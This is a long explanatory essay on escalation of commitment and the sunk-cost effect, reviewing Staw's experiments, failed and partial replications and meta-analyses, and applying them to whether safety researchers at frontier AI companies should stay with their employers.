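# Escalation of commitment to an organization's strategy after personal investment

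## What is escalation of commitment, and how could it apply to an employer's strategy?

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a chosen course of action after feedback that it is failing. A company may keep funding a product that a rival has beaten, or a government may send more troops into a war it is losing. Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, first demonstrated the pattern in a 1976 experiment with business students. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it ever since, mostly in decisions about money.

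People also invest in organizations, often because they believe in their aims. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Some of their employees joined mainly to reduce the risks of AI and expected the job to give them a say in how the technology develops. If these safety staff later find evidence that they have little say, their decision about whether to stay has roughly the same structure as the decisions in the experiments. This similarity doesn't show that they tend to decide wrongly, since staying may well be the right choice.

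### The features of the situation

Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, describe a situation that combines sunk costs, negative feedback, and a decision between escalating and de-escalating. Sunk costs are money, time, effort or reputation already spent that no later choice can recover. Negative feedback is information that the course is doing worse than people expected when they chose it. De-escalating means reducing or ending the investment. The decision follows an earlier choice, and it matters a good deal who made that choice.

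*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) uses a scenario that contains every element of escalation of commitment. The participants were 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm, and each imagined running one of its divisions. Six months earlier, the division had set aside $100,000 to win a client, hoping for a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000 when the client began leaning towards a competitor. The manager could keep the remaining $40,000 or risk it on a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. That chance is worth $20,000 on average, so continuing is a poor bet.

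Researchers disagree about whether escalation is a mistake by definition. Barton and colleagues define it as continued commitment despite information that the course is failing. In their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases where objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise. They add that putting more into a failing investment is often the best choice.

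The stricter definition suits a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the odds, but not an AI company, where nobody knows the odds and people disagree about whether staying is wise. The looser definition is more useful here because it describes what people do without judging whether they are right to do it. Persistence is broader still and covers continuing any course of action, mistaken or not. Someone who stays ten years at a company that keeps meeting their hopes has persisted without escalating. If they then stay another three years after bad news, they have escalated in the looser sense, though perhaps for excellent reasons.

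### The sunk-cost effect

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue something more readily because of what one has already spent on it. It overlaps with escalation, but either can occur without the other.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine holding non-refundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend. One ticket had cost $100 and the other $50, and the student expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip, although the only thing in its favour was its higher price. This is not a case of escalation, because neither trip is failing or needs more money.

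In a field test, the same researchers sold season tickets at a university theatre at full price or at one of two discounts, in random order. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The evidence is weak because each group had fewer than twenty people, though they were real theatregoers spending real money.

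Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, distinguish utilization decisions, in which the buyer has paid in full and only has to decide whether to use the purchase, from progress decisions, in which a project needs further investment before it yields anything and stopping forfeits what has already been invested. Escalation of commitment occurs in progress decisions. Roth and colleagues treat the sunk-cost effect as one of several causes of escalation, along with the wish to justify the earlier choice.

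Staying at an AI company is mostly a progress decision, because each further year is a new investment and much of the influence that safety staff hope to have is still to come.

### Why standard theory ignores sunk costs

Economists hold that a decision should depend only on the costs and benefits it can still change. Suppose a project has used nine units of money and needs one more to finish. Finishing it will return two units on average, while the best alternative use of that last unit will return three.

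- Finish the project: −9 − 1 + 2 = −8
- Use the last unit elsewhere: −9 − 1 + 3 = −7

The alternative is better by one unit. The nine appears in both lines, so it cancels, as any amount would. More generally, let S be the amount already spent, c the next outlay, V the expected return from continuing, and W the expected return from the best alternative. Continuing is better when V − c − S > W − c − S, which simplifies to V > W.

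The rule can also favour finishing. If finishing returned five units instead of two, the total would be −5 for finishing and −7 for stopping, so the right decision would be to finish. The project would still lose money overall, with ten units spent and five returned, but that loss is no reason to stop. Contrary to the standard argument, some philosophers argue that honouring past investment can be rational in its own right.

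Past spending can still matter to a decision about the future if it has changed how much work remains. If nine of ten units are done, only one is left. This complicates Arkes and Blumer's best-known scenario, in which the president of an airline company has put $10 million into a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90% complete when another firm starts selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish. When nothing had been spent on the plane yet and an employee proposed spending the last $1 million on it, only 10 of 60 agreed.

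Arkes and Blumer worried that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they reran the second version with a price of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students agreed. But these students would have had to pay $10 million for a plane that the first group could get for $1 million, so some of the gap may reflect the difference in price rather than the money already spent. The ski trips avoid this problem because both are already paid for.

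For a safety researcher who has spent six years at a company and is deciding whether to stay, the comparison is between what another year there would achieve and what a year elsewhere would. The six years are spent either way, so they aren't a reason to stay, but the trust and inside knowledge gained in that time are if they would make the next year more useful.

### The influence premise

Many safety staff joined these companies because they believed that working at, or running, a frontier AI company gives safety-minded people real influence over how AI develops. This belief can be called the influence premise, and it has one version about companies and another about individuals.

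Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the first version. It argued that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety research would therefore need an institution that can work with such models and also prioritizes safety. Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety's sake might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

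The version about individuals is that an employee can change what the company does, for instance through research it adopts or advice it follows. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that such a role may be the highest-impact option for some readers, but that some of these roles may be extremely harmful. It asks anyone who takes one to be willing to leave.

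Either version can be true without the other. A company might change the habits of its industry while paying little attention to a particular researcher, or it might listen closely to its safety staff and have no effect on its rivals. Commercial success doesn't show whether either version is true.

Negative feedback is also harder to interpret here than in the engineering firm's scenario, where the client is visibly moving toward a competitor. Even when the company releases a model over their objections, staff cannot see what it would have released if they had never worked there.

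### What safety staff may have invested

Kelly and Milkman count time, labour and emotional energy as investments, along with money. Arkes and Blumer give the example of someone who stays in a terrible job after a year of training for it. For safety staff, the likely investments are years of work, careers they gave up, public endorsements, friendships and shares in the company. Part of most of these investments can't be recovered, while the rest still depends on what the person does next.

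| Investment | Gone whatever happens | Still depends on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Time spent in the job and in training for it | How to spend the coming years |
| Forgone careers | Openings that other people have since filled | Openings that remain |
| Public endorsement | The statements already on record | The embarrassment, or the credit, of a reversal |
| Friendships | The effort that went into them | Whether they survive a departure or a dispute |
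| Equity | The work that earned it | Shares not yet earned, and the value of shares already held |

Under the standard rule, only the sunk costs in the middle column are irrelevant to the decision. A researcher who stays because resigning would "waste" five years is counting a sunk cost. Shares that vest next spring are a future benefit, so a researcher who stays for them isn't making that mistake, but may have a conflict of interest, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

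The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the conflict when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) grants that a decision in favour of safety can cost employees who hold equity a lot of money. He planned to accept the shares for now, keep the question under review, and arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

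In the comments on the post, an Anthropic employee said the company matches donations of equity three to one on up to half of the holding for relatively early employees, and one to one on up to a quarter for later employees. For staff who plan to donate their shares, a fall in the share price is a loss to their causes as well as to themselves. In another reply, an employee listed the pressures on their own judgment, including their social surroundings and a stable, high-status job, and put equity far down the list. This is one person's introspection, and another commenter objected that people do not notice everything that influences them.

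### Leaders, recruits and champions

The responsibility effect is the finding that people invest more in a failing option when they chose it themselves than when someone else did. Applying it to an AI company requires asking what each person there chose.

Leaders decided that building frontier models was a good route to safety, and they control the budget for that strategy. The experiments resemble their position most closely. Feldman and Wong's participants read that they were the vice president of a technology firm and had "personally initiated" a $10 million project, and that half the money had been spent. Arkes and Blumer's students played the role of company presidents.

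Barton and colleagues told half of their managers that they had authorized a project's spending themselves, and the other half that a predecessor had. Recruits are like the managers who inherited the project with respect to their employer's strategy, which was already in place when they chose the job, but like those who authorized it with respect to their own careers. Barton and colleagues point out that commitment to a failing course is a broader idea than commitment to a job, but that escalation can develop in decisions about a job too. So the experiments give more reason to expect recruits to hold on to the job than to expect them to defend the strategy.

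Champions argued for the strategy in public, whether or not they helped choose it. Kelly and Milkman mention what may be the closest parallel in the research, in which supervisors who had supported a clerical worker's hiring or promotion later rated that worker too favourably. But a supervisor's support has some influence on a hiring decision, while a researcher who defends an employer in an essay may have had no say in its strategy, so extending the finding to champions is only a reasonable guess.

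These roles can overlap, but a person can also hold one without another that an outsider would expect to accompany it. Carlsmith, for example, is a recruit but hardly a champion. He chose to join Anthropic and explained his choice publicly, but in the same post he wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at an acceptable level of risk.

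People may be swayed by money already spent even when they had no responsibility for spending it. When Arkes and Blumer retold the aircraft story about a company in the third person, 37 of 58 students still wanted to finish the plane. That was a majority, though a smaller share than among students who imagined being the company's president. In a second comparison, using ski trips that the student had won instead of bought, removing the personal stake made no significant difference. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

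### Ways to de-escalate

Participants in these experiments can usually do little except fund the project or stop, but an employee has more choices. A safety researcher who doubts part of their employer's strategy can move to a role that contributes less to that part, withdraw a public endorsement while keeping the job, stay and oppose the strategy from inside, or resign. Resigning is not always the most complete way to withdraw, because a person can resign and still hold shares in the company and defend it.

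Employment also differs from most of the scenarios because a job continues unless the employee acts to leave. Feldman and Wong tested the effect of this kind of default. In one version, the project ended unless the vice president acted to release the next budget. In the other, it continued unless the vice president acted to stop it. Among 82 students in Hong Kong, willingness to proceed averaged 57 out of 100 when proceeding required action and 40 when stopping did. Over four experiments, the gap was 0.37 standard deviations, a modest effect. Feldman and Wong's explanation is that bad news makes people want to act, whatever the action is. Experiments that ask for fresh money may therefore overstate the pull to stay in a job. On the other hand, resigning can have serious consequences, unlike ticking a box to cancel an imaginary project.

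Some staff have used the options short of resignation. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. A reply to Carlsmith's post notes that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. Others left and kept working on the same problem. Jade Leung, for example, led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

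Leaders can de-escalate without closing the company. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should unilaterally drop out of the AI race and turn to advocacy or safety research that it gives away.

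## What did Staw's experiments find, and have they been repeated?

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment tested whether people put more money into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves than when someone else had. Staw had circulated the study two years earlier as a working paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The business case used in the experiment became a standard task in research on escalation. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results.

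### The company case

About 240 business students volunteered in return for course credit. Each played the head of finance at the A & S Company, a fictional maker of home and industrial appliances whose earnings were falling. The board had decided to spend an extra $10 million on research and development in one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The participant had to choose which division would get the full amount.

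Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) reprinted the figures from Staw's original materials in *Escalation Bias*. Over ten years, annual earnings fell from $15.31 million to a loss of $0.81 million at Industrial Products, and from $14.42 million to a loss of $0.12 million at Consumer Products. Sales were growing slowly at both. Neither division was clearly the better choice based on these figures. After choosing one, participants briefly explained their choice in writing.

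The case then jumped ahead five years. One division had recovered and was earning $1.28 million a year, while the other was losing $4.16 million. Some participants learned that the division they had chosen had recovered, and others that it had got worse. The board now had another $20 million for research and development, which participants could divide between the divisions in any proportion.

About half of the participants made both decisions. The rest read that someone else at the company had made the first choice, and they decided only how to divide the $20 million. In both cases, the first choice could have good or bad results, so Staw had four groups.

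### Choice and bad results together

Among the 119 participants who made the first choice themselves, those whose division had done badly gave it an average of 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, while those whose division had done well gave it 46.0%, or $9.2 million. Participants who had inherited the choice favoured the failing division less strongly.

This pattern is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Here the interaction is the difference between two gaps:

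(own choice, bad results − own choice, good results) − (inherited choice, bad results − inherited choice, good results)

Staw found that the gap was larger for people who had made their own choice, at 64.8 − 46.0 = 18.8 percentage points, than for people who had inherited it. The two gaps would have been equal, and the interaction zero, if everyone had simply concluded from bad results that a division needed more research money, or if people had favoured their own division by the same amount whatever its results. Neither explanation is therefore enough by itself.

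The experiment supports two claims that are easily confused. The first is that people who chose a project invest more in it after bad results than after good ones. The second, called the responsibility effect, is that people invest more in a failing project if they chose it than if they inherited it. Some of the best-known replications contradict the first claim but don't test the second.

Neither claim implies that anyone in the experiment made a mistake. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the case doesn't contain enough information to work out which division would give the better return, and a participant could defend investing in either. A struggling division might need research more than a healthy one does. Schultze and colleagues (2012) explain that researchers usually get round this problem by using the people who inherited the decision as a benchmark, because they should have a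 more or less impartial view of it. If those who chose the project invest more than the benchmark group, their earlier choice has presumably affected their judgment. But the benchmark group is also made up of students, and they could be wrong too.

### What happens when the bad news continues

Staw's participants reacted to one round of bad news, whereas people in a failing venture usually get several. Staw and Frederick Fox continued the work in *Escalation*, a 1975 working paper on what determines commitment, and published it in 1977. They encouraged other researchers to try the design in new settings, as long as people first chose a course of action and could later escalate or withdraw.

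According to Armstrong and colleagues, later experiments with repeated feedback led Bruce McCain in 1986 and Howard Garland and Stephanie Newport in 1991 to conclude that escalation occurs at first but does not persist as the bad news continues. Armstrong and colleagues mention that people may hold on early because they think the first investment was too small or hasn't had time to work. Those beliefs are sensible after one disappointing report but become harder to hold after several.

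This limits what we can learn about a long career from the original result. A safety researcher who responds to one bad year by trying harder resembles Staw's participants, but a one-shot experiment does little to explain why the same researcher would still be there after six bad years.

### Replications that tested only people who chose

In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986), Ming Singer and Alan Singer repeated only the part of Staw's experiment in which participants made the first choice and got bad results. In Staw's study, this group gave the failing division 64.8% of the money. The 96 people in the Singers' replication gave it an average of 46%, according to Armstrong and colleagues. The Singers concluded that no escalation had occurred. They also found that personality mattered. For example, participants who tended to see events as outside their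 control cut the failing division's funding, while those who saw themselves as in control divided the money about equally. The study couldn't test the responsibility effect because it had no group that inherited the first choice.

Armstrong and colleagues expected to find escalation when they ran a larger set of tests, again only with people who had made the first choice. They kept Staw's figures and the written explanation, but changed the spending from research and development to advertising or product design. In some versions they also relabelled the five years of results as five quarters, to see whether people stick with an investment longer when it has had less time to pay off. The percentages below are the average share of the $20 million that participants gave to the division they had first chosen.

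| Spending decision | Results cover | Participants | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (Staw) | Five years | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, MBA students | Five years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Five years | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Five quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Five years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
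| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Five quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Five years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Five quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, people gave slightly less to a failing division than to a successful one. Both exceptions were advertising decisions with quarterly results, and neither difference was statistically significant. The shares averaged 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones across all seven comparisons. Some of the groups were very small, but a gap like Staw's 18.8 points should have been visible across 365 people.

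The change of setting might explain some of the difference, since people expect advertising to work quickly and research to take years. But product design is much closer to research, and the results there supported Staw's claim no better. Participants typically said they wanted to spread the money because they were uncertain, and to avoid abrupt changes until they knew more. Armstrong and colleagues also report that Barton and colleagues found no escalation in a decision about selling expenses. Barton and colleagues thought this might be because the decision was familiar to their participants, who all came from one organization.

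All this is strong evidence against the idea that people who choose a project generally invest more after bad news than after good. It is much weaker evidence about the responsibility effect. Armstrong and colleagues took that effect as established and didn't include anyone who had inherited the decision.

### A replication of the full design

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did include people who had inherited the decision. They translated Staw's case into Polish and recruited 425 people through social media, word of mouth and a paid online panel. The survey had no questions to check whether people were paying attention, so the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 200 seconds or took more than 3,000, which left 365 participants.

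Participants used a slider to divide the $20 million, and on average they gave more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). Who had made the first choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.83), and there was no sign of an interaction between choice and results (p = 0.70). Białek and colleagues describe the preference for successful projects as consistent with Staw's findings, which is puzzling because Staw's participants who made their own choice gave more to the failing division.

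The participants do not seem to have answered carelessly. Only 40 took the easy option of splitting the money equally, and excluding them hardly changed the results. Białek and colleagues also tested whether people who are good with numbers, or who tend to check their first intuitions, escalate less. They found no evidence of either, but this was a weak test of what causes escalation because the sample showed none.

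The study would probably have detected a large responsibility effect but could have missed a modest one. Białek and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between two groups, but that figure fits a comparison between two halves of the whole sample. The responsibility effect concerns only the people who received bad results, about half the sample. With roughly 90 of them in each group, an 80% chance of detection requires a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

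Białek and colleagues also deliberately left out one step of Staw's procedure, in which participants who made the first choice had to justify it briefly in writing. They reasoned that Staw's hypothesis doesn't involve written justification and that writing about a choice makes people remember the relevant information better. If only the people who chose had to write, a difference between them and the people who inherited the decision might come from the writing.

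This is a fair criticism of the original design, but removing the written explanation may also have weakened the feeling of responsibility that Staw was trying to study. Someone who has written down why Consumer Products deserves $10 million has committed to a reason as well as a choice, and may feel more responsible when the division fails. Clicking an option in an online survey is a much weaker commitment. If the responsibility effect depends on people having defended their choice, both results could be correct.

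Armstrong and colleagues' experiments count somewhat against this defence of Staw, because they kept the written explanation and still found that people gave no more money after bad results than after good ones. But no group in these experiments inherited the first choice from someone else, so they can't show whether writing increases the effect of responsibility. A direct test would run the full design with two sets of people and ask only one set to justify the first choice in writing. The result would matter for safety staff, some of whom have publicly explained at length why they joined their employer.

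### Other tests of Staw's result

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in June 2025, contains preregistered replications of three influential studies of escalation and regret aversion, the tendency to avoid choices that one might later regret. In a preregistered study, researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as the one they were looking for. The replication of Staw partially supported the original results, whereas Białek and colleagues had failed to replicate them.

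FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists only two replications of Staw's study in its online atlas. One is Białek and colleagues' failed attempt, and the other is a 2022 study by Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt on handing over responsibility, with results the atlas records as mixed. The list begins in 2021, so it omits the earlier failed replications by Singer and Singer and by Armstrong and colleagues.

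Some of the older successes are missing too. Despite their own results, Armstrong and colleagues describe many successful replications and extensions, including a 1982 study of personnel decisions by Max Bazerman and colleagues. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that neither was necessary. People can apparently escalate their commitment to a project they aren't responsible for, which fits Arkes and Blumer's finding that many students would finish another company's obsolete plane.

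### Responsibility with real money at stake

In most of these studies the money was imaginary, so participants could defend an earlier choice without losing any money. Experiments with real consequences are rarer, and their results conflict.

In a 1998 experiment by Kirby and Davis, participants ran a small company by solving anagrams with a particular strategy. After everyone received the same false report that the strategy was doing badly, those who had chosen it themselves invested more in continuing with it. Participants believed that their profits would earn them raffle tickets, but everyone got the same number. Marcello Negrini, Arno Riedl and Matthias Wibral, however, found no responsibility effect in a 2020 experiment with real payments. Their participants made the first investment without knowing its cost or its chance of success, so they perhaps had little reason to feel responsible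 for the outcome.

In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) re-examined Staw's question using real payments and no deception, as experimental economics usually requires. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. This suggests that responsibility matters when money is at stake, at least in combination with a loss.

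The most detailed evidence comes from *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023), which used a simplified form of poker. In the first experiment, 51 people each played 100 rounds against a computer for a bonus of up to €7.80. At each stage, the player could bet more points to reveal another card or give up the round and keep the remaining points. The player made every bet in half of the rounds and, in the other half, took over after the computer had placed some bets at random. When the chance of losing was the same, players were more likely to continue after their own bets than after the computer's, and the difference was larger when they were likely to lose.

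Players might simply have distrusted a computer that bet at random. The second experiment, with 49 people, dealt with this by adding a computer adviser that bet only when the odds were favourable. Players knew how both advisers worked. They started each round with 150 points, and the first bet cost 50. If they stopped at that point, they kept 100 points. If they bet the remaining 100, they received 300 for a win and nothing for a loss. Ignoring ties, which are rare, and writing p for the chance of losing, the best decision is to continue when

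300 × (1 − p) > 100, or p < 2/3.

The 50 points from the first bet don't appear in this rule, and neither does the identity of whoever placed it.

Whether players continued still depended on who had placed the bet. They continued least often after the random adviser's bets, more often after the good adviser's, and most often after their own. Yet players knew that the good adviser calculated the odds, so their own bets gave them no better reason to continue. In a third experiment, which was preregistered and had 80 participants, players were again more likely to continue after their own bets than after the good adviser's.

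Before the game in the second experiment, Doerflinger and colleagues also asked players whether they would bet on each hand. People tend to choose what they already favour, and may stick with it for that reason alone. In Staw's study, everyone who made the first choice had picked the division they preferred, whereas many of those who inherited it would presumably have picked the other one. The poker players did continue more often with hands they had favoured from the start, but whether they had placed the first bet themselves still made a difference after allowing for this.

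The correction is probably incomplete. In their own rounds, players reached the second decision only if they chose to bet, while an adviser could take them there with a hand they would have given up. A player who said beforehand that they wouldn't bet on a hand, but then did, had evidently grown more hopeful about it, and the earlier yes-or-no answer couldn't capture that change. Some of the apparent effect of responsibility could therefore still be optimism about the cards.

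In the second experiment, responsibility made players more willing to continue whether their hands were good or bad. This lost them points when their hands were bad but helped when they were good, because players otherwise tended to give up good hands too early.

### How much confidence the responsibility effect deserves

Staw found that people give more to a project they chose when it fails than when it succeeds, but this finding deserves little confidence as a general rule. Armstrong and colleagues failed to find the effect in seven comparisons, and Białek and colleagues found that people preferred the successful project. The effect may still hold in some circumstances, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that bad news about a company will make its employees more committed to it.

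The responsibility effect is more likely than not to be real, though probably smaller and less dependable than Staw's experiment suggested. The best reason to believe in it is the poker experiments, in which players gave up real money by continuing with bad hands after their own bets. But those experiments involved only 180 people, who played for a few euros and had no career or reputation at stake. The best reason to doubt the effect is Białek and colleagues' null result, but that study removed a step that may have mattered and could have missed a modest effect. Pooled estimates from many more experiments give a better idea of the effect's size.

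The evidence supports a mild suspicion that safety staff find it harder to judge an employer impartially once they have chosen to work there. It is not a reason to assume that a particular person who stays is mistakenly escalating their commitment. If the poker results apply to careers at all, the attachment that keeps some people in a hopeless job too long may also keep others from leaving a worthwhile one after a bad year.

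## How large is the effect across studies, and does it appear in real organizations?

The evidence is stronger for the sunk-cost effect than for the responsibility effect. Across experiments, people who have spent more on something are on average about half a standard deviation more willing to continue. Field studies of supervisors, banks and basketball teams also find that people stick with earlier choices, but those people often knew things the researchers didn't, or had something to gain by doing so.

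### The average sunk-cost effect

Roth and colleagues searched seven databases for research from 1976 to 2013, including theses and working papers. They kept studies that varied how much money someone had already spent and then measured whether the person carried on. This left 45 studies and about 100 effect sizes (98 by the abstract's count). Each effect size compares people who had spent a lot with people who had spent little or nothing:

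d = (average after high spending − average after low or no spending) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It was 0.58 for using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for continuing an unfinished project, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An effect of 0.44 is moderate. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who spent more will be keener to continue than a randomly chosen person who spent less about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if spending made no difference.

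The studies disagree with one another far more than chance would explain. A statistic called Q adds up how far the individual results lie from the average. With 100 results, it should come to about 99 if they differ only by chance, but here it came to 1,337. The share of the variation that chance can't account for is therefore

(1,337 − 99) ÷ 1,337 = 0.93, or 93%.

So the average is a poor guide to any particular setting, especially one as unlike the experiments as a career at an AI company.

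Journals tend to prefer positive results, which may make the average too high. One common check asks how many unpublished studies with no effect it would take to pull the average down to 0.2, which researchers usually call small. Using the formula that Roth and colleagues give, the answer is

100 × (0.496 ÷ 0.2 − 1) = 148.

That is a large number of unpublished studies, but the formula treats the published results as accurate, so it doesn't correct for bias if researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

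The effect of money already spent is also hard to isolate, because spending on a project usually changes along with other things. In 1990, Howard Garland found that people grew steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent rose. But a project that has used 90% of its budget is normally close to completion too, and people like to finish things. Roth and colleagues accept that they can't separate these influences, so their 0.44 is best read as how much keener people are to continue when more money has gone in, for whatever reason.

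Time changed the effect in opposite directions for the two kinds of decision. People gradually stop minding what they paid for a ticket, and the effect was weaker when more time had passed since the payment. For unfinished projects, the effect was stronger after a long delay. Roth and colleagues suggest that the time itself may feel like an investment, though the projects in these studies also tended to take more money as they went on. The evidence gives no reason to expect someone's attachment to an unfinished project to fade by itself.

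Few participants were experienced professionals. Among the studies of unfinished projects, only three samples consisted of non-students who knew some economics. Student samples showed somewhat larger effects, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Familiarity with economics didn't reliably reduce the effect.

An earlier and smaller meta-analysis found a larger effect. Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, pooled 20 experiments and found that the effect was large, and stronger for information technology projects. Kovács (2024), in *The impact of financial and behavioural sunk costs on consumers' choices*, reviewed research on consumers but didn't calculate a new average effect.

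### What goes with more or less escalation

Roth and colleagues left out the search term "escalation of commitment" to isolate sunk costs. The main meta-analysis of escalation itself, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), compared the causes that researchers had proposed over 35 years. The table lists the main features of projects and people that it linked to escalation.

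| | More escalation | Less escalation |
|---|---|---|
| The project | Uncertainty about the decision, a good recent trend, an initial preference for the option | A riskier decision, information about what else the money could do, gathering more information |
| The person | Money or time already spent, responsibility for the first decision, confidence, experience, a threat to self-image, closeness to completion | Expecting to regret continuing, a description of the choice in terms of gains |

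Sunk costs and responsibility are both associated with more escalation, as expected. Experience is too, which is more surprising because experts might be expected to know when to stop. But experts may also have better reasons to continue, and the correlation doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

Sleesman and colleagues thought people escalate partly to save face, and considered a threat to the ego "one of the most powerful drivers" (quoted in *Pride before the fall*, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2017). Among the social influences they examined, however, group cohesion mattered most and public evaluation of the decision had little effect, which fits poorly with an explanation based on reputation. There was much less research at the organizational level, where the clearest influence was a conflict between a manager's interests and the employer's.

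Despite these findings, people may usually respond to bad news. In one of Ronay and colleagues' experiments, 105 students in Amsterdam considered three times whether to invest €1,000 in a company. The expected return was €1,300 at first, then €1,030, then €860. Their average willingness to invest fell from 76% to 36% to 27%. Some were still willing to invest at an expected loss, but most of the decline came while the investment was still expected to make a profit.

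*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* reports a recent preregistered study of 400 participants that repeated Staw's experiment and is a good guide to the size of the responsibility effect. Participants who had chosen a failing division gave it an average of $8.41 million of the new money, while those who had inherited it gave $6.99 million. The difference is about 0.29 standard deviations, well below the average sunk-cost effect. The difference was larger for successful divisions ($11.49 million and $9.02 million), which looks more like a general fondness for one's own choice than a special reaction to failure.

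### How well the classic demonstrations hold up

Much of the confidence in the sunk-cost effect goes back to Arkes and Blumer, whose experiments are less conclusive than their reputation suggests. Their theatre study is the most persuasive because it involved real purchases. Full-price subscribers used more tickets than discounted ones in the first half of the season, but the discount had no significant effect over the whole season. The first-half finding relies on comparing full-price buyers with each discount group, and both differences were significant only under a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction. Both would have narrowly missed significance under the more usual two-sided test.

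The size of the discount also made little difference. Subscribers who saved $7 used almost as many tickets in the first half as those who saved $2. If people were trying to get their money's worth, those with the larger discount should have gone less often. Perhaps any discount makes a ticket feel less valuable, but the groups were so small that the pattern could also be due to chance.

The ski-trip question has a different weakness, because students answered it in much the same way when they had no sunk cost. When the trips were prizes, 51% chose the expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, compared with 54% of those who imagined paying. Both groups may have assumed that a trip costing twice as much must be better, despite what the question told them.

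Arkes and Blumer put the ski-trip question to 181 more students to find out whether studying economics helps. About a third chose the expensive trip, whether or not they had taken economics. Students who answered in an economics class and had studied sunk costs that term did no better than the rest. This agrees with Roth and colleagues' finding on economics training. The share choosing the expensive trip was 20 percentage points lower than in the first group, which shows how much answers to one short question can vary.

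The story of the obsolete plane gives a much clearer result. Support for the plane rose from 17% to 85% when most of the money was already spent, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

In another experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among the 76 students who read that most of the money had been spent, and 34 among the 82 who read that the company had yet to start. Past spending therefore seems to make people more hopeful as well as more reluctant to stop. The researchers couldn't tell whether the optimism leads people to continue or people adopt it afterwards to justify continuing.

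People may find the effect hard to spot in themselves. A safety researcher who stays because of the years already invested may never think about those years, and may just be slightly too confident that the next year will go well. But the difference was only 7 points on a 100-point scale, enough to change the decision only if it was already close.

In Arkes and Blumer's third-person version of the story, students were less keen to finish the plane, but they were also less keen to start it from scratch (5%, compared with 17% of those who imagined being president). What matters is how much past spending raised support in each version:

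- Reader is the president: 85% − 17% = 68 points
- Reader is an outsider: 64% − 5% = 59 points

So most of the effect remained without any personal involvement. If that holds in real organizations, bringing in someone who had no part in the decision would help less than expected, because the outsider also knows how much the company has spent.

### When the stakes are real

Nobody in the plane experiment stood to lose anything. Effects tend to be smaller and less regular when people decide about their own money.

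In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), participants worked at a task to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. 23% kept the lottery they had worked for. Some of them may have valued it more just because it was theirs (the endowment effect), but the researchers calculate that this explains only about a third of the result. That leaves roughly 15% of participants who apparently kept their lottery because of the work they had put in.

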